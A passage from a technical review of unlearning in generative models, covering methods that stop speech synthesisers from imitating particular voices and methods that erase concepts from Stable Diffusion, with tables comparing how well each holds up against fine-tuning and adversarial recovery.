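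The exceptions are also quite precise. Kim and colleagues selected recordings of retain speakers that had a similarity above 0.40 to some recording of a forget speaker. When these recordings were used as samples, TGU scored 0.622, nearly the same as the original model's 0.637, whereas SGU scored 0.411. If TGU had only weakened imitation of voices close to the forgotten ones, its score should have dropped most for these speakers. The model must instead have learned to tell them apart from the ten, which requires information about what the ten sound like.

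The changes during training suggest the same conclusion. In the first tenth of the steps, forget similarity fell quickly and retain similarity also fell, but retain similarity recovered during the rest of the training. The model may have first imitated everyone less and only later limited this to the ten speakers.

It doesn't follow the rule perfectly, as a change in a sampling setting shows. At each step of generation, Voicebox combines a prediction v(x, y), which uses the voice sample and the text, with a prediction v(∅), which uses neither:

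v̂ = (1 + α) · v(x, y) − α · v(∅)

Kim and colleagues normally set α to 0.7. With the same TGU model and different values of α, they obtained:

| α | Forget similarity | Retain similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.265 | 0.552 |
| 0.3 | 0.198 | 0.583 |
| 0.7 | 0.169 | 0.631 |
| 1.0 | 0.187 | 0.629 |

Setting α to zero, with the weights unchanged, raised similarity for forget speakers from 0.169 to 0.265. Kim and colleagues attribute this to greater reliance on the voice sample. That cannot be the whole explanation, because greater reliance should also have raised similarity for retain speakers, which instead fell from 0.631 to 0.552.

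Whatever the cause, some of the forgotten voice still seems to reach the model's output. A score of 0.265 is far below that of a successful imitation, but if the model ignored the sample completely, the score should be no higher than for a voice the original model produces from text alone. Kim and colleagues do not report that baseline, and the average of 0.09 for real recordings of different people is only a rough substitute. They also tested the forgotten speakers only on audiobook recordings. The rule depends on recognising the speaker, so it might work less well on a noisy telephone call, where that is harder.

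## Speaker unlearning in F5-TTS and StyleTTS2

Kim and colleagues used Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU) to stop Voicebox from imitating ten people, with little loss in its ability to imitate anyone else, but they tried it on only that architecture. In 2026, two other groups worked on F5-TTS and StyleTTS2, both available to download. Each group compared its own method with a version of TGU, and neither version worked nearly as well as the original had on Voicebox.

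### Subtracting a voice during generation

Lee and colleagues developed TruS, which leaves the weights alone and edits the model's activations while it generates speech. F5-TTS, like Voicebox, turns noise into speech in a series of steps, and at each step the data passes through a stack of layers. TruS first needs a reference point. Lee and colleagues ran the model on recordings of 30 people who had not opted out, one recording each, and averaged the activations separately for every layer and step. If P is this average and X is the activation for a person who has opted out, the direction in which that person differs from the average is

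S = (X − P) / ‖X − P‖

TruS then subtracts the part of X that lies along this direction:

X′ = X − α (X · S) S, with α = 1.2

Because S has length 1, the edit multiplies the component of X along S by 1 − α. Setting α to 1 would remove that component. TruS uses 1.2, which reverses the component's sign and leaves it at 0.2 times its original size.

It applies the edit only in layers where X and P differ enough, and within those layers only at the steps where they differ more than usual. These are the results for ten speakers from F5-TTS's training data and ten from outside it:

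| Speakers | Similarity before | Similarity after | Word error rate before | Word error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 0.657 | 0.477 | 3.36% | 3.25% |
| Outside the training data | 0.668 | 0.488 | 2.03% | 3.26% |

Similarity fell by 0.180 in both groups, but much of the voice remained. Editing every layer lowered the first group's score only slightly further, to 0.462, so the layers that TruS skips are not the main reason the voice persisted.

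Lee and colleagues also tested whether TruS preserves emotion, using recordings of acted emotional speech. Emotional similarity barely changed, from 0.732 to 0.723, while speaker similarity fell from 0.217 to 0.131. But the unmodified model was hardly imitating these speakers if it scored only 0.217, so TruS had little to remove. The test would be more convincing on voices that F5-TTS copies well.

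TruS suppresses capabilities without removing them. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the model can still do everything it could before. Turning off the edit returns similarity to 0.657 without any training, so a relearning test would have nothing to measure. Lertpetchpun and colleagues point out that this kind of protection works only while the developer controls the server.

The developer keeps a list of people who have opted out and applies TruS's edit only to their samples, so the system must also identify whose voice a sample contains. For everyone else, Lee and colleagues report the unmodified model's scores, which is correct if the system never confuses one person with another. They do not measure how often it would. A missed match would let the model imitate someone who had opted out, and a false match would give another customer the wrong voice.

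Lertpetchpun and colleagues show that such a check can flag the wrong speakers. They placed a filter in front of StyleTTS2 that compared each voice sample with recordings of one forgotten speaker. If the similarity exceeded 0.86, the default threshold of their speaker-recognition model, the filter replaced the sample with someone else's. Similarity between the original sample and the output fell from 0.88 to 0.63 for the forgotten speaker, but it also fell from 0.87 to 0.63 for everyone else, evidently because the filter mistook almost everyone for the forgotten speaker.

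### Why Teacher-Guided Unlearning did worse on F5-TTS

Lee and colleagues used the published code to apply TGU and the simpler Sample-Guided Unlearning (SGU) to F5-TTS. They also fine-tuned the model on everyone except the ten speakers. Training times are for two A6000 graphics processors:

| Method | Forget similarity | Retain similarity | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original F5-TTS | 0.657 | 0.678 | – |
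| Fine-tuning without the ten | 0.656 | 0.654 | 52 hours |
| SGU | 0.106 | 0.290 | 48 hours |
| TGU | 0.510 | 0.549 | 430 hours |

On Voicebox, TGU had lowered similarity by 0.539 for the ten speakers and 0.018 for strangers. On F5-TTS, it lowered similarity by 0.147 for the ten and 0.129 for the retain speakers, so it mostly made the model worse at imitating people in general. SGU suppressed the ten voices far more strongly, but the model also lost most of its ability to imitate anyone else.

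The two papers' use of different embedding models to measure similarity can't explain the result, since SGU scored 0.106 on the F5-TTS scale, well below 0.510. Too little training is also unlikely to explain it. When Kim and colleagues repeated their experiment on a Voicebox model trained on a smaller collection, 10,000 steps of TGU were enough to reduce similarity from 0.503 to 0.184. In later work, Kim, Kang and colleagues needed 29 hours for 10,000 steps on two A100 processors. F5-TTS is a different model and the A6000 is slower, but 430 hours probably allowed many more than 10,000 steps.

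The training data may be part of the reason. TGU works only if the model can distinguish a forgotten speaker from everyone else. Voicebox was trained on audiobooks, whereas F5-TTS was trained on Emilia, a larger and more diverse multilingual collection. Speakers may be harder to recognise across more varied recordings. TGU also needs a teacher model that generates clear speech in a random voice when given no sample to copy. If F5-TTS does this worse than Voicebox, the training examples it produces will be worse.

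The settings may also matter. Kim and colleagues chose theirs for Voicebox, and Lee and colleagues do not describe searching for better ones for F5-TTS. Researchers often put less effort into tuning a competing method than their own. Listening to what F5-TTS produces without a voice sample would be a fairly easy way to check one of these explanations.

### Redirecting forgotten voices in StyleTTS2

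Lertpetchpun and colleagues call their task Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning. In StyleTTS2, a style encoder turns a recording into a vector that describes the voice and manner of speaking. A diffusion module learns to generate these vectors, and a decoder uses them to produce speech. Lertpetchpun and colleagues retrained the diffusion module for 60,000 steps and froze everything else.

Each training example has the style of a retain speaker as its target. Half the time, the researchers replaced that speaker's reference recording with one from a forget speaker but kept the target, so the module learned to respond to a forgotten voice with somebody else's. In Teacher-Guided Poisoning (TGP), their adaptation of TGU, the target comes from a frozen copy of the original diffusion module. In Encoder-Guided Poisoning (EGP), it comes directly from the style encoder. They also tried adding a triplet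 loss:

max(0, ‖z − z_target‖² − ‖z − z_forget‖² + 0.3)

Here z is the module's output, and z_forget is the style of a forget speaker. The loss reaches zero only when the output is closer to the target than to the forgotten style by at least 0.3.

This method does change weights, but its design also suggests that it suppresses the forgotten voices rather than removing them. Training changes only the module that supplies a vector to the decoder, so the style encoder can still encode those voices and the decoder can still produce them if it receives the right vector.

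Lertpetchpun and colleagues measured the similarity between each output and its reference recording, then compared the scores for retain and forget speakers using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen output for a retain speaker has a higher similarity score than one for a forget speaker. An AUC of 0.5 means the two groups are indistinguishable, and an AUC of 1 means every retain score is higher than every forget score.

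The table shows results for speakers from the training data. In the "perfect swap", the researchers leave the model unmodified and replace every forget speaker's sample with a retain speaker's, using their knowledge of which speakers are in each group.

| Forget speakers | Method | AUC | Forget similarity | Retain similarity | Forget word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 2.72% |
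| 1 | Perfect swap | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 2.57% |
| 1 | EGP | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 3.00% |
| 1 | EGP with triplet loss | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 7.86% |
| 15 | Perfect swap | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 2.56% |
| 15 | EGP | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 2.85% |
| 15 | EGP with triplet loss | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 3.94% |
| 100 | Perfect swap | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 2.54% |
| 100 | EGP | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 2.91% |
| 100 | EGP with triplet loss | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 5.25% |

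EGP with the triplet loss has the best AUC, 0.95, but that score overstates how well it works. The perfect swap gives the user clear speech in an unrelated person's voice, which is about the best result possible, and it scores only 0.90. EGP with the triplet loss scores higher because its outputs are less like the forgotten speaker than an ordinary stranger's voice would be. Its word error rate nearly tripled, and an automatic estimate of naturalness fell from 4.27 to 3.38 out of 5. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suspect that the triplet loss pushes the style vector outside the range of natural voices, where the decoder cannot handle it. This damage raises the AUC, much as the noise that KL maximisation produced on Voicebox improved plain similarity scores.

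Suppression also weakens as the number of forget speakers grows. With 100 forget speakers, plain EGP leaves their similarity at 0.81, barely below the 0.83 for retain speakers. The triplet loss raises the AUC to 0.64 but makes speech in both groups' voices harder to understand. Lertpetchpun and colleagues explain that the styles of 100 people overlap, so pushing an output away from one forgotten voice can move it towards another. The module also has to recognise many more people as exceptions. TGU on Voicebox showed no such decline, with forget similarities of 0.164, 0.159 and 0.169 for one, three and ten speakers, but Kim and colleagues did not test more than ten.

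TGP did no better with 100 speakers. Similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.78 for the forget speakers and from 0.87 to 0.79 for the retain speakers, giving an AUC of 0.53. As with TGU on F5-TTS, the training mostly weakened imitation of both groups.

### What the worst-case measure detects

Lertpetchpun and colleagues introduced Forget Set Similarity (FSSIM) to check whether an output that no longer resembles its reference speaker still resembles someone else who asked to be forgotten. They compare each output with the average embedding of each forget speaker except the one in the reference recording. Avg-FSSIM is the mean of all these similarities, while Max-FSSIM is the mean of only the highest similarity for each output.

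Max-FSSIM was 0.91 for every method with 15 forget speakers from the training data, and between 0.91 and 0.95 with 100. Lertpetchpun and colleagues conclude that worst-case leakage of forgotten identities remains unsolved. But the perfect swap also scored 0.91 with 15 speakers and 0.94 with 100, the same as the original model. Its outputs imitate retain speakers, whose resemblance to anyone in the forget set is coincidental. With 14 or 99 other people to compare against, at least one will usually sound similar, and the maximum tends to rise as the list grows.

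In the same results, with 15 speakers, the unmodified model's outputs had a similarity of 0.88 to the recordings they were imitating, but 0.91 to the closest other person in the forget set. This gap probably comes from how Max-FSSIM is calculated, rather than from the model being better at imitating the wrong people. Max-FSSIM compares an output with a person's average embedding, which smooths out the peculiarities of individual recordings and so tends to give higher scores than a comparison with a single recording. The 0.86 threshold is therefore a poor test of whether an output passes for another speaker in the forget set.

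A high Max-FSSIM may thus reflect natural resemblance rather than leakage. To separate the two, researchers could calculate the same score for real recordings of retain speakers and report how much higher the model's outputs score. Compared with the nearest available baseline, the perfect swap, the outputs score no higher with 15 speakers and at most 0.01 higher with 100. An average over all outputs could still hide leakage for particular people.

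### Three similarity scales

These similarity scores cannot be compared directly across the papers. A score of 0.63 indicates successful imitation on the Voicebox scale, but in the StyleTTS2 experiments the perfect swap scores 0.63 with an unrelated voice. Kim and colleagues used the embedding model WavLM-TDCNN, Lee and colleagues cite ECAPA-TDNN, and Lertpetchpun and colleagues used another version of WavLM, which gives high scores even to pairs of different speakers.

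A rough comparison is possible by asking how far each method moved the score from a normal imitation towards an unrelated voice:

| Model and method | Imitation | Unrelated voice | After suppression | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicebox, TGU, 10 speakers | 0.708 | 0.09 | 0.169 | 87% |
| F5-TTS, TGU, 10 speakers | 0.657 | 0.106 | 0.510 | 27% |
| F5-TTS, TruS, 10 speakers | 0.657 | 0.106 | 0.477 | 33% |
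| StyleTTS2, EGP, 15 speakers | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 56% |
| StyleTTS2, EGP, 100 speakers | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 29% |

The values for an unrelated voice come from pairs of real recordings for Voicebox, from SGU's output for F5-TTS and from the perfect swap for StyleTTS2. The percentages are too crude to rank methods with similar results, but the gap between Voicebox and the other two models is large enough to remain even if the percentages are off by a good deal. Neither of the newer papers tests whether listeners still recognise the forgotten voices.

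### Speakers outside the training data

Lee and colleagues argue that most opt-out requests will come from people whose recordings were never in the training data. They present TruS as the first method that works for such people, but Kim and colleagues had already used TGU successfully for one such person. Lee and colleagues did not test TGU on people outside the training data.

Lertpetchpun and colleagues even found people outside the training data easier to suppress than those in it. With 15 speakers, TGP had an AUC of 0.76 for people outside the data and 0.66 for people in it. They suggest this is because the model represents its training speakers more strongly. However, EGP's scores were almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.77, and the highest score for people outside the data, 0.81, came with a word error rate of 18.17%. The single-speaker comparisons depend heavily on who the speaker was. On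 this evidence, people outside the training data are at least no harder to suppress.

With TruS, a developer needs one recording of the person, while TGU required a new round of training and, on Voicebox, used about 15 minutes of audio per speaker.

### When the next person asks

A new unlearning request can also undo an earlier one. Kim, Kang and colleagues found that making Voicebox forget a second speaker with TGU largely restored its imitation of the first, and they developed CORTIS to prevent this. One simpler remedy, penalising large changes to the weights at each request, failed: similarity to the first speaker rose from 0.229 after the first request to 0.344 after the second and 0.638 after the third, close to the original 0.721. Another allowed each request to change only the 30% of weights most important for forgetting the new speaker, but similarity to the first speaker still rose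 back to 0.553. If such restricted updates can bring a voice back, the unlearned model was probably still close to being able to imitate it.

A developer could instead repeat the unlearning training for everyone who has asked to be forgotten. By the third request this would take 87.5 hours, up from 29 for a single request, and the developer would have to keep recordings it had promised to delete. Kim, Kang and colleagues also tried unlearning each speaker separately from the original model and merging the changes. The third speaker then scored 0.563, and the developer would have to keep the original model, which can still imitate all three speakers.

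CORTIS takes about 3.5 hours for the third request and needs no old recordings. But it does keep a record, calculated from those recordings, of which weights mattered for each forgotten speaker and the directions in which training moved those weights. Kim, Kang and colleagues object to the merging method partly because its saved models would reveal a direction specific to each speaker. A milder version of that objection seems to apply to CORTIS's records.

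TruS avoids interference between requests altogether, because each new person is just another entry on a list.

### Relearning tests in speech

None of the 2026 studies of speaker unlearning measures how quickly fine-tuning would restore a forgotten voice. Kim, Kang and colleagues leave fine-tuning attacks on the released weights as an open problem, and Lertpetchpun and colleagues leave recovery tests to future work. *ROVER* proposes a method for unlearning several identities that is meant to withstand relearning, but it does not study speech models.

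In their 2025 recovery experiment, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned Voicebox on the forgotten speakers' recordings. With 15 minutes of audio per speaker, similarity rose from 0.169 to 0.735, but the experiment had no control model that had never been trained on those speakers. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control, though it tests languages rather than voices. The researchers trained speech recognisers on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to simulate what happens to children adopted abroad. In one case, German followed by French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9% within 4,000 training updates. The part of the original model that writes out the text scored 25.4% when given shuffled audio, so by this measure the recogniser had lost its German completely. Yet models trained this way relearned their first language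 14% faster than models that had never learned it. This is a ratio R of only about 1.15, so most of the ability had gone but a trace remained.

Plantinga and colleagues also used a control model that had started with a related language, to test whether the faster learning came from the lost language itself or from a general familiarity with similar sounds. The model that had lost the language still learned faster than this control, but the advantage disappeared when they replaced its earliest layers with those of a model that had never learned the language.

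The 14% figure does not carry over to speaker unlearning. The recognisers lost a language because their training no longer included it, whereas methods like TGU train against one person's voice while still rewarding imitation of everyone else's. But researchers could use a similar design: continue training an unlearned F5-TTS or StyleTTS2 model on retain speakers alone, and count the training steps before it imitates the forgotten speakers again. The control could again be a model that identifies voices only by label.

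## Concepts erased from image generators

Concept erasure edits an image generator so that it stops producing a named style, object or kind of content. Researchers have tested whether erased concepts return when the generator is trained further on unrelated pictures, and with most erasure methods they do. This kind of test is missing for speech.

### How a prompt guides the image

Much of this research uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model with public weights. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, often over 50 steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. At each step t, a network called the U-Net receives the noisy image x_t and the prompt c and predicts the noise, ε(x_t, c, t).

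The prompt reaches the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. A text encoder first turns each word into a vector e, which cross-attention multiplies by two matrices to get a key W_K e and a value W_V e. Cross-attention then compares each region of the image with the keys to find the relevant words, and mixes in the values of those words. The two matrices therefore determine how the text influences the image, as *TRACE* (2025) explains.

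To make images follow the prompt more closely, Stable Diffusion uses classifier-free guidance. The U-Net predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε(x_t, t) + α[ε(x_t, c, t) − ε(x_t, t)], with α > 1

Voicebox combines its two predictions in the same way, except that its formula has 1 + α where this one has α.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

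Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, turned guidance around and trained the reversed version into the weights. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), starts from the distribution of images they would like the model to have:

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

Here P is the original model's distribution, c is the concept and η sets the strength of the erasure. P(c | x) is how strongly the original model associates image x with the concept. If the concept is "golf ball" and η is 1, the probability of an image with P(c | x) = 0.9 falls by a factor of 90 relative to that of an image with P(c | x) = 0.01.

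Taking logarithms, applying Bayes' rule to P(c | x) and differentiating with respect to x gives

∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P(x) − η[∇log P(x | c) − ∇log P(x)]

A diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to a gradient of this kind, with the sign reversed. Each term can therefore be replaced by a prediction from a frozen copy of the original model, written ε*:

target = ε*(x_t, t) − η[ε*(x_t, c, t) − ε*(x_t, t)]

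A training step goes as follows:

1. Have the model in training partly denoise an image for the prompt c.
2. Have the frozen copy predict the remaining noise twice, with and without the prompt.
3. Combine the two predictions into the target.
4. Adjust the weights so that the new model's prediction for the prompt c moves towards the target.

Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times. They need no pictures of the concept, only its name.

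For one number in the compressed image, the frozen copy might predict 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for "golf ball", a difference of 0.3. With η = 1, the erased model's training target for "golf ball" is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction was 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. If the erased model meets its target and still predicts 0.2 without a prompt, its guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05. The prompt now shifts the prediction by 2.25 away from golf balls, the same amount it used to shift it towards them.

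The formula for P_new describes a model that is less likely to draw golf balls under any prompt, but this training only sets a target for the prompt that names them. A model could meet that target by changing how it responds to those words while retaining everything it has learned about golf balls. Teacher-Guided Unlearning has a similar weakness, because a speech model can satisfy it by recognising the speakers it was trained to forget.

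The outcome also depends on which weights the training changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which Gandikota and colleagues recommend for erasing an artist's style, because users normally name the artist in the prompt. ESD-u changes the other layers and has a broader effect, which suits erasing nudity, because nudity can appear in images even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

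In a test on ten kinds of object, ESD-u lowered the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object from 78.2% to 12.6% on average. Accuracy on the other nine fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Churches were the hardest to erase, with recognition falling only from 73.8% to 54.2%, and the model sometimes removed the crosses but left the buildings. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, the number of images with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134, compared with 417 for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data.

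Raising the erasure strength, η, from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity erased from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

Gandikota and colleagues described the removal as permanent and wrote that it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The claim is reasonable when ESD is compared, as they compared it, with filters and guidance rules that a user can switch off. But they did not test the effect of training the erased model further.

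### Editing cross-attention directly

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes the key and value matrices without any gradual training. For each matrix W_old, it looks for a new matrix W that minimises

Σ_erase ‖W e − W_old e′‖² + Σ_keep ‖W e − W_old e‖²

The first sum makes an erased concept's vector e produce the output that a replacement vector e′ used to produce. For example, a celebrity's name might then have the same effect as "a person". The second sum keeps the output for other concepts unchanged. Because this is a least-squares problem, a formula gives the best W in one calculation. The related method MACE combines a similar formula with LoRA fine-tuning.

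UCE leaves the parts of the U-Net that draw faces unchanged. If the model could draw a particular celebrity before the edit, it probably still has much of what it needs to do so, but the celebrity's name no longer activates it.

### Concepts that return after unrelated training

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and some of them on version 2.1 as well. In one task they erased 100 celebrities, then fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on 250 generated images of ten other celebrities. In another they erased cars, ships and birds, then fine-tuned on 40 images of things like trout, bees and roses. They used LoRA for every method except UCE, for which they fine-tuned all the weights. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept when the prompt named it, in version 1.4:

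| Method | Celebrities before | Celebrities after | Objects before | Objects after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Some rows are weak evidence because the method had erased little to begin with, as with SalUn on objects. EraseDiff on celebrities is a much clearer case, where the share of recognisable images rose from zero to 69.3%. After Suriyakumar and colleagues erased ten celebrities with MACE, only 20 steps of fine-tuning restored some of the model's ability to generate them.

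The experiment has no control model that was never trained on the erased concepts, but the celebrity task hardly needs one. A model cannot learn what Jennifer Aniston looks like from pictures of ten other people, so the information must have survived the erasure.

The fine-tuning images were generated, and if the original Stable Diffusion had produced them, training on them might have pulled the weights back towards their original state in general. Later work makes this unlikely to explain the whole effect. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) used images from a different model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, to avoid such contamination. After ESD-u had erased golf balls, fine-tuning on only 50 images of other things still brought them back.

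Erased concepts also occasionally appeared for prompts that didn't mention them. After fine-tuning, a prompt for an aeroplane could produce a car, even though cars had been erased. This happened for at most 0.8% of 2,000 prompts, and never with three of the methods.

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified, linear diffusion model. Let C be the directions in weight space that belong to the forgotten concept, and S the directions in which fine-tuning pushes the weights. They prove that the part of the fine-tuning gradient lying in C has a size of at least

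2√((1 − s_t) · γ)

where s_t is the share of the image signal that remains at step t and γ is the smallest overlap with C of any direction in S. They conclude that any overlap at all makes some return inevitable. This seems too strong, because if even one direction in S is orthogonal to C, γ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that erasure left no trace of the concept in the weights. Anything that returns in this model must come from the new training, so the theorem describes learning from scratch and can't explain how a network recovers a face it was not shown.

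UCE held up best in the experiment. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that this is because it maps a name to a more general concept and changes only cross-attention, so training on other celebrities would not reconnect the erased names. UCE's result on violent and hateful content, which has no single name, also changed little after fine-tuning, from 64.9% to 67.0%, but UCE had left most of that content in place to begin with.

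### Two accounts of erasure

Tests in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) suggest that UCE, despite its durability, removes concepts less thoroughly than the other methods. The paper distinguishes two ways erasure could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer leads the model to the concept, but the model may still be able to draw it. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still guides the model toward the concept, but the model has become unlikely to produce it and draws something similar instead.

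Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three painting styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and used four families of tests:

- An optimiser searches for an input that makes the erased model produce the concept. Textual inversion searches for a new word vector, and UnlearnDiffAtk searches for an altered prompt.
- The erased model receives visual context. It either fills a hole in a picture of the concept or finishes an image that the original model began.
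- The sampler adds extra noise between steps, so that the model explores more possible images.
- The researchers strengthen the erasure gradually and observe what the model draws in place of the concept.

These are the shares of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, along with accuracy on unrelated concepts:

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Finishing an image after 10 of 50 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
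|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |

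With ordinary prompts, all seven methods looked almost equally good. Under textual inversion, their scores ranged from 0.6% to 71.2%, and UCE did worst. UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD fit the description of avoidance. Gradient ascent withstood every test in the table, and task vectors came fairly close. STEREO resisted the optimisation-based attacks but often completed an image of the erased concept that the original model had started.

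The methods that withstood the tests did the most damage to the model's ability to draw other things. After gradient ascent, the model drew unrelated objects correctly only about half the time. This general damage explains some of its low scores on the erased concept, but not a score of 0.6%, since the model could still draw many other things.

The hole-filling test is harder to interpret because the classifier was applied to the whole picture, including the part the researchers had left visible, so a model could score well whatever it put in the hole. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the pictures completed by the edited models, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model.

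The gradual test supports the distinction less directly. As the erasure grew stronger, gradient ascent and task vectors came to produce a consistent substitute for the concept, while ESD produced varied images like those generated without a prompt. Lu and colleagues concede that avoidance can also lead to a consistent substitute. UCE produces one by design, because it assigns each erased name a replacement.

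A low score can also depend on routine settings such as the choice of sampler. Lu and colleagues report that erased concepts appeared close to 0% of the time with the usual deterministic sampler. Standard samplers that add some randomness at each step raised the rate to between 13% and 21% for ESD-u, ESD-x and UCE, without any special input.

*Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) reports that an erased model can suppress a concept with one starting noise and draw it with another, for the same prompt. This happened with ESD and with Receler, which adds small trained components to the model. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that a prompt that looks safe in an initial test can therefore produce the concept later. An evaluator who generates one image per prompt learns little about any single prompt. By the 3/n rule, even 30 clean images from the same prompt are compatible with a failure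 rate of about 10%.

These results do not establish that gradient ascent removed anything. Lu and colleagues left the weights of the erased models unchanged during their tests, so they did not measure how quickly the concepts would return with training. UCE resisted fine-tuning in one study but kept the most recoverable knowledge in the other. The two studies used different concepts, but together they suggest that an erasure can last because nothing reconnects the concept's name to it, even though the model can still draw the concept.

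### Erasure that survives fine-tuning

In 2026, several groups tried to make erasure last. Aladawi and colleagues added a hardening step to models that had already forgotten a concept. They recorded the U-Net's activations for concepts that look similar to the erased one and found the main directions in those activations. They then trained the erased model for another 100 steps, removing the part of each update that lay along those directions. CORTIS uses the same kind of projection to protect earlier requests in Voicebox.

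To test the result, they fine-tuned on images from ten groups of concepts, from the closest to the erased concept to the furthest from it. They counted a concept as having returned when a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of images and a second similarity score had nearly recovered. Without hardening, Van Gogh's style returned to the ESD-u model at checkpoint 6 and golf balls at checkpoint 1. Hardening prevented the style from returning and delayed the return of golf balls to checkpoint 4. Meta-Unlearning, an earlier defence that simulates later fine-tuning during erasure, prevented golf balls from returning but only delayed the return of Van Gogh's style to checkpoint 7.

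The success with Van Gogh was narrow, with recognition peaking at 28.6%, just under the 30% threshold. Aladawi and colleagues claim that hardening ensures later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure, but their procedure restricts only the 100 steps they run themselves. Someone who fine-tunes the model afterwards can change the weights in any direction. For golf balls erased with ESD-x, hardening made no difference at any setting tested.

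Receler resisted fine-tuning without hardening. Recognition afterwards was still 0% for Van Gogh and at most 20% for golf balls. But Receler is one of the two methods with which an erased concept can reappear from a different random start, so resistance to fine-tuning again doesn't guarantee that the concept is gone.

In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the small units within an attention layer. Some heads hardly change during ordinary fine-tuning. Li and colleagues suspected that if erasure alters these heads, later training tends to restore their original behaviour. Their method, SHACE, keeps the 30 most stable heads fixed during erasure, so that only the other weights change.

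They erased guns from Stable Diffusion, then taught the model to draw a particular dog from four photographs using DreamBooth, a common fine-tuning technique. The table shows how often the model produced a gun before and after this fine-tuning. They measured FID before the fine-tuning. It compares generated images of everyday scenes with real ones, and lower scores are better.

| Method | Standard test, before | Standard test, after | UnlearnDiffAtk, before | UnlearnDiffAtk, after | FID |
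|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% | 32.8 |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 36% | 48% | 35.6 |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% | 33.5 |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% | 32.1 |
| SHACE, no heads fixed | 0% | 34% | 4% | 44% | 31.2 |
| SHACE, 30 random heads fixed | 2% | 4% | 34% | 42% | 31.9 |
| SHACE, 30 least stable heads fixed | 0% | 4% | 28% | 38% | 31.0 |

SHACE's erasure lasted well, including under two fine-tuning methods that Li and colleagues had not used to choose the heads. Fixing the heads reduced image quality only slightly, with FID rising from 31.2 to 32.1. Both scores are for erased models, so the loss in quality relative to the unedited model may be larger.

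The last two rows cast doubt on the explanation. On the standard test, fixing 30 random heads, or even the 30 least stable ones, protected the erasure just as well as fixing the stable ones. Fixing the stable heads worked better under UnlearnDiffAtk, but most of that advantage existed before the fine-tuning. Leaving some heads unchanged during erasure may therefore matter more than which heads they are.

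Durability of this kind is also a weaker property than removal. Li and colleagues trained on dogs, people and vases, and acknowledge that neither SHACE nor existing methods of its kind can guarantee that a concept stays erased if someone trains on it directly. A relearning test would have to include such training, along with a control model never trained on the concept.

### Rebuilding a concept from its parts

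A control model that never saw a zebra might still draw something close to one if it knows about horses and black-and-white stripes. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, credit image generators with "powerful compositional ability". An erased model that draws zebras may likewise be building them from parts instead of retrieving a stored concept, which is a difficulty for all of this research.

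The mathematics of guidance shows how this could work. If the features A and B are independent given the image, then up to a constant

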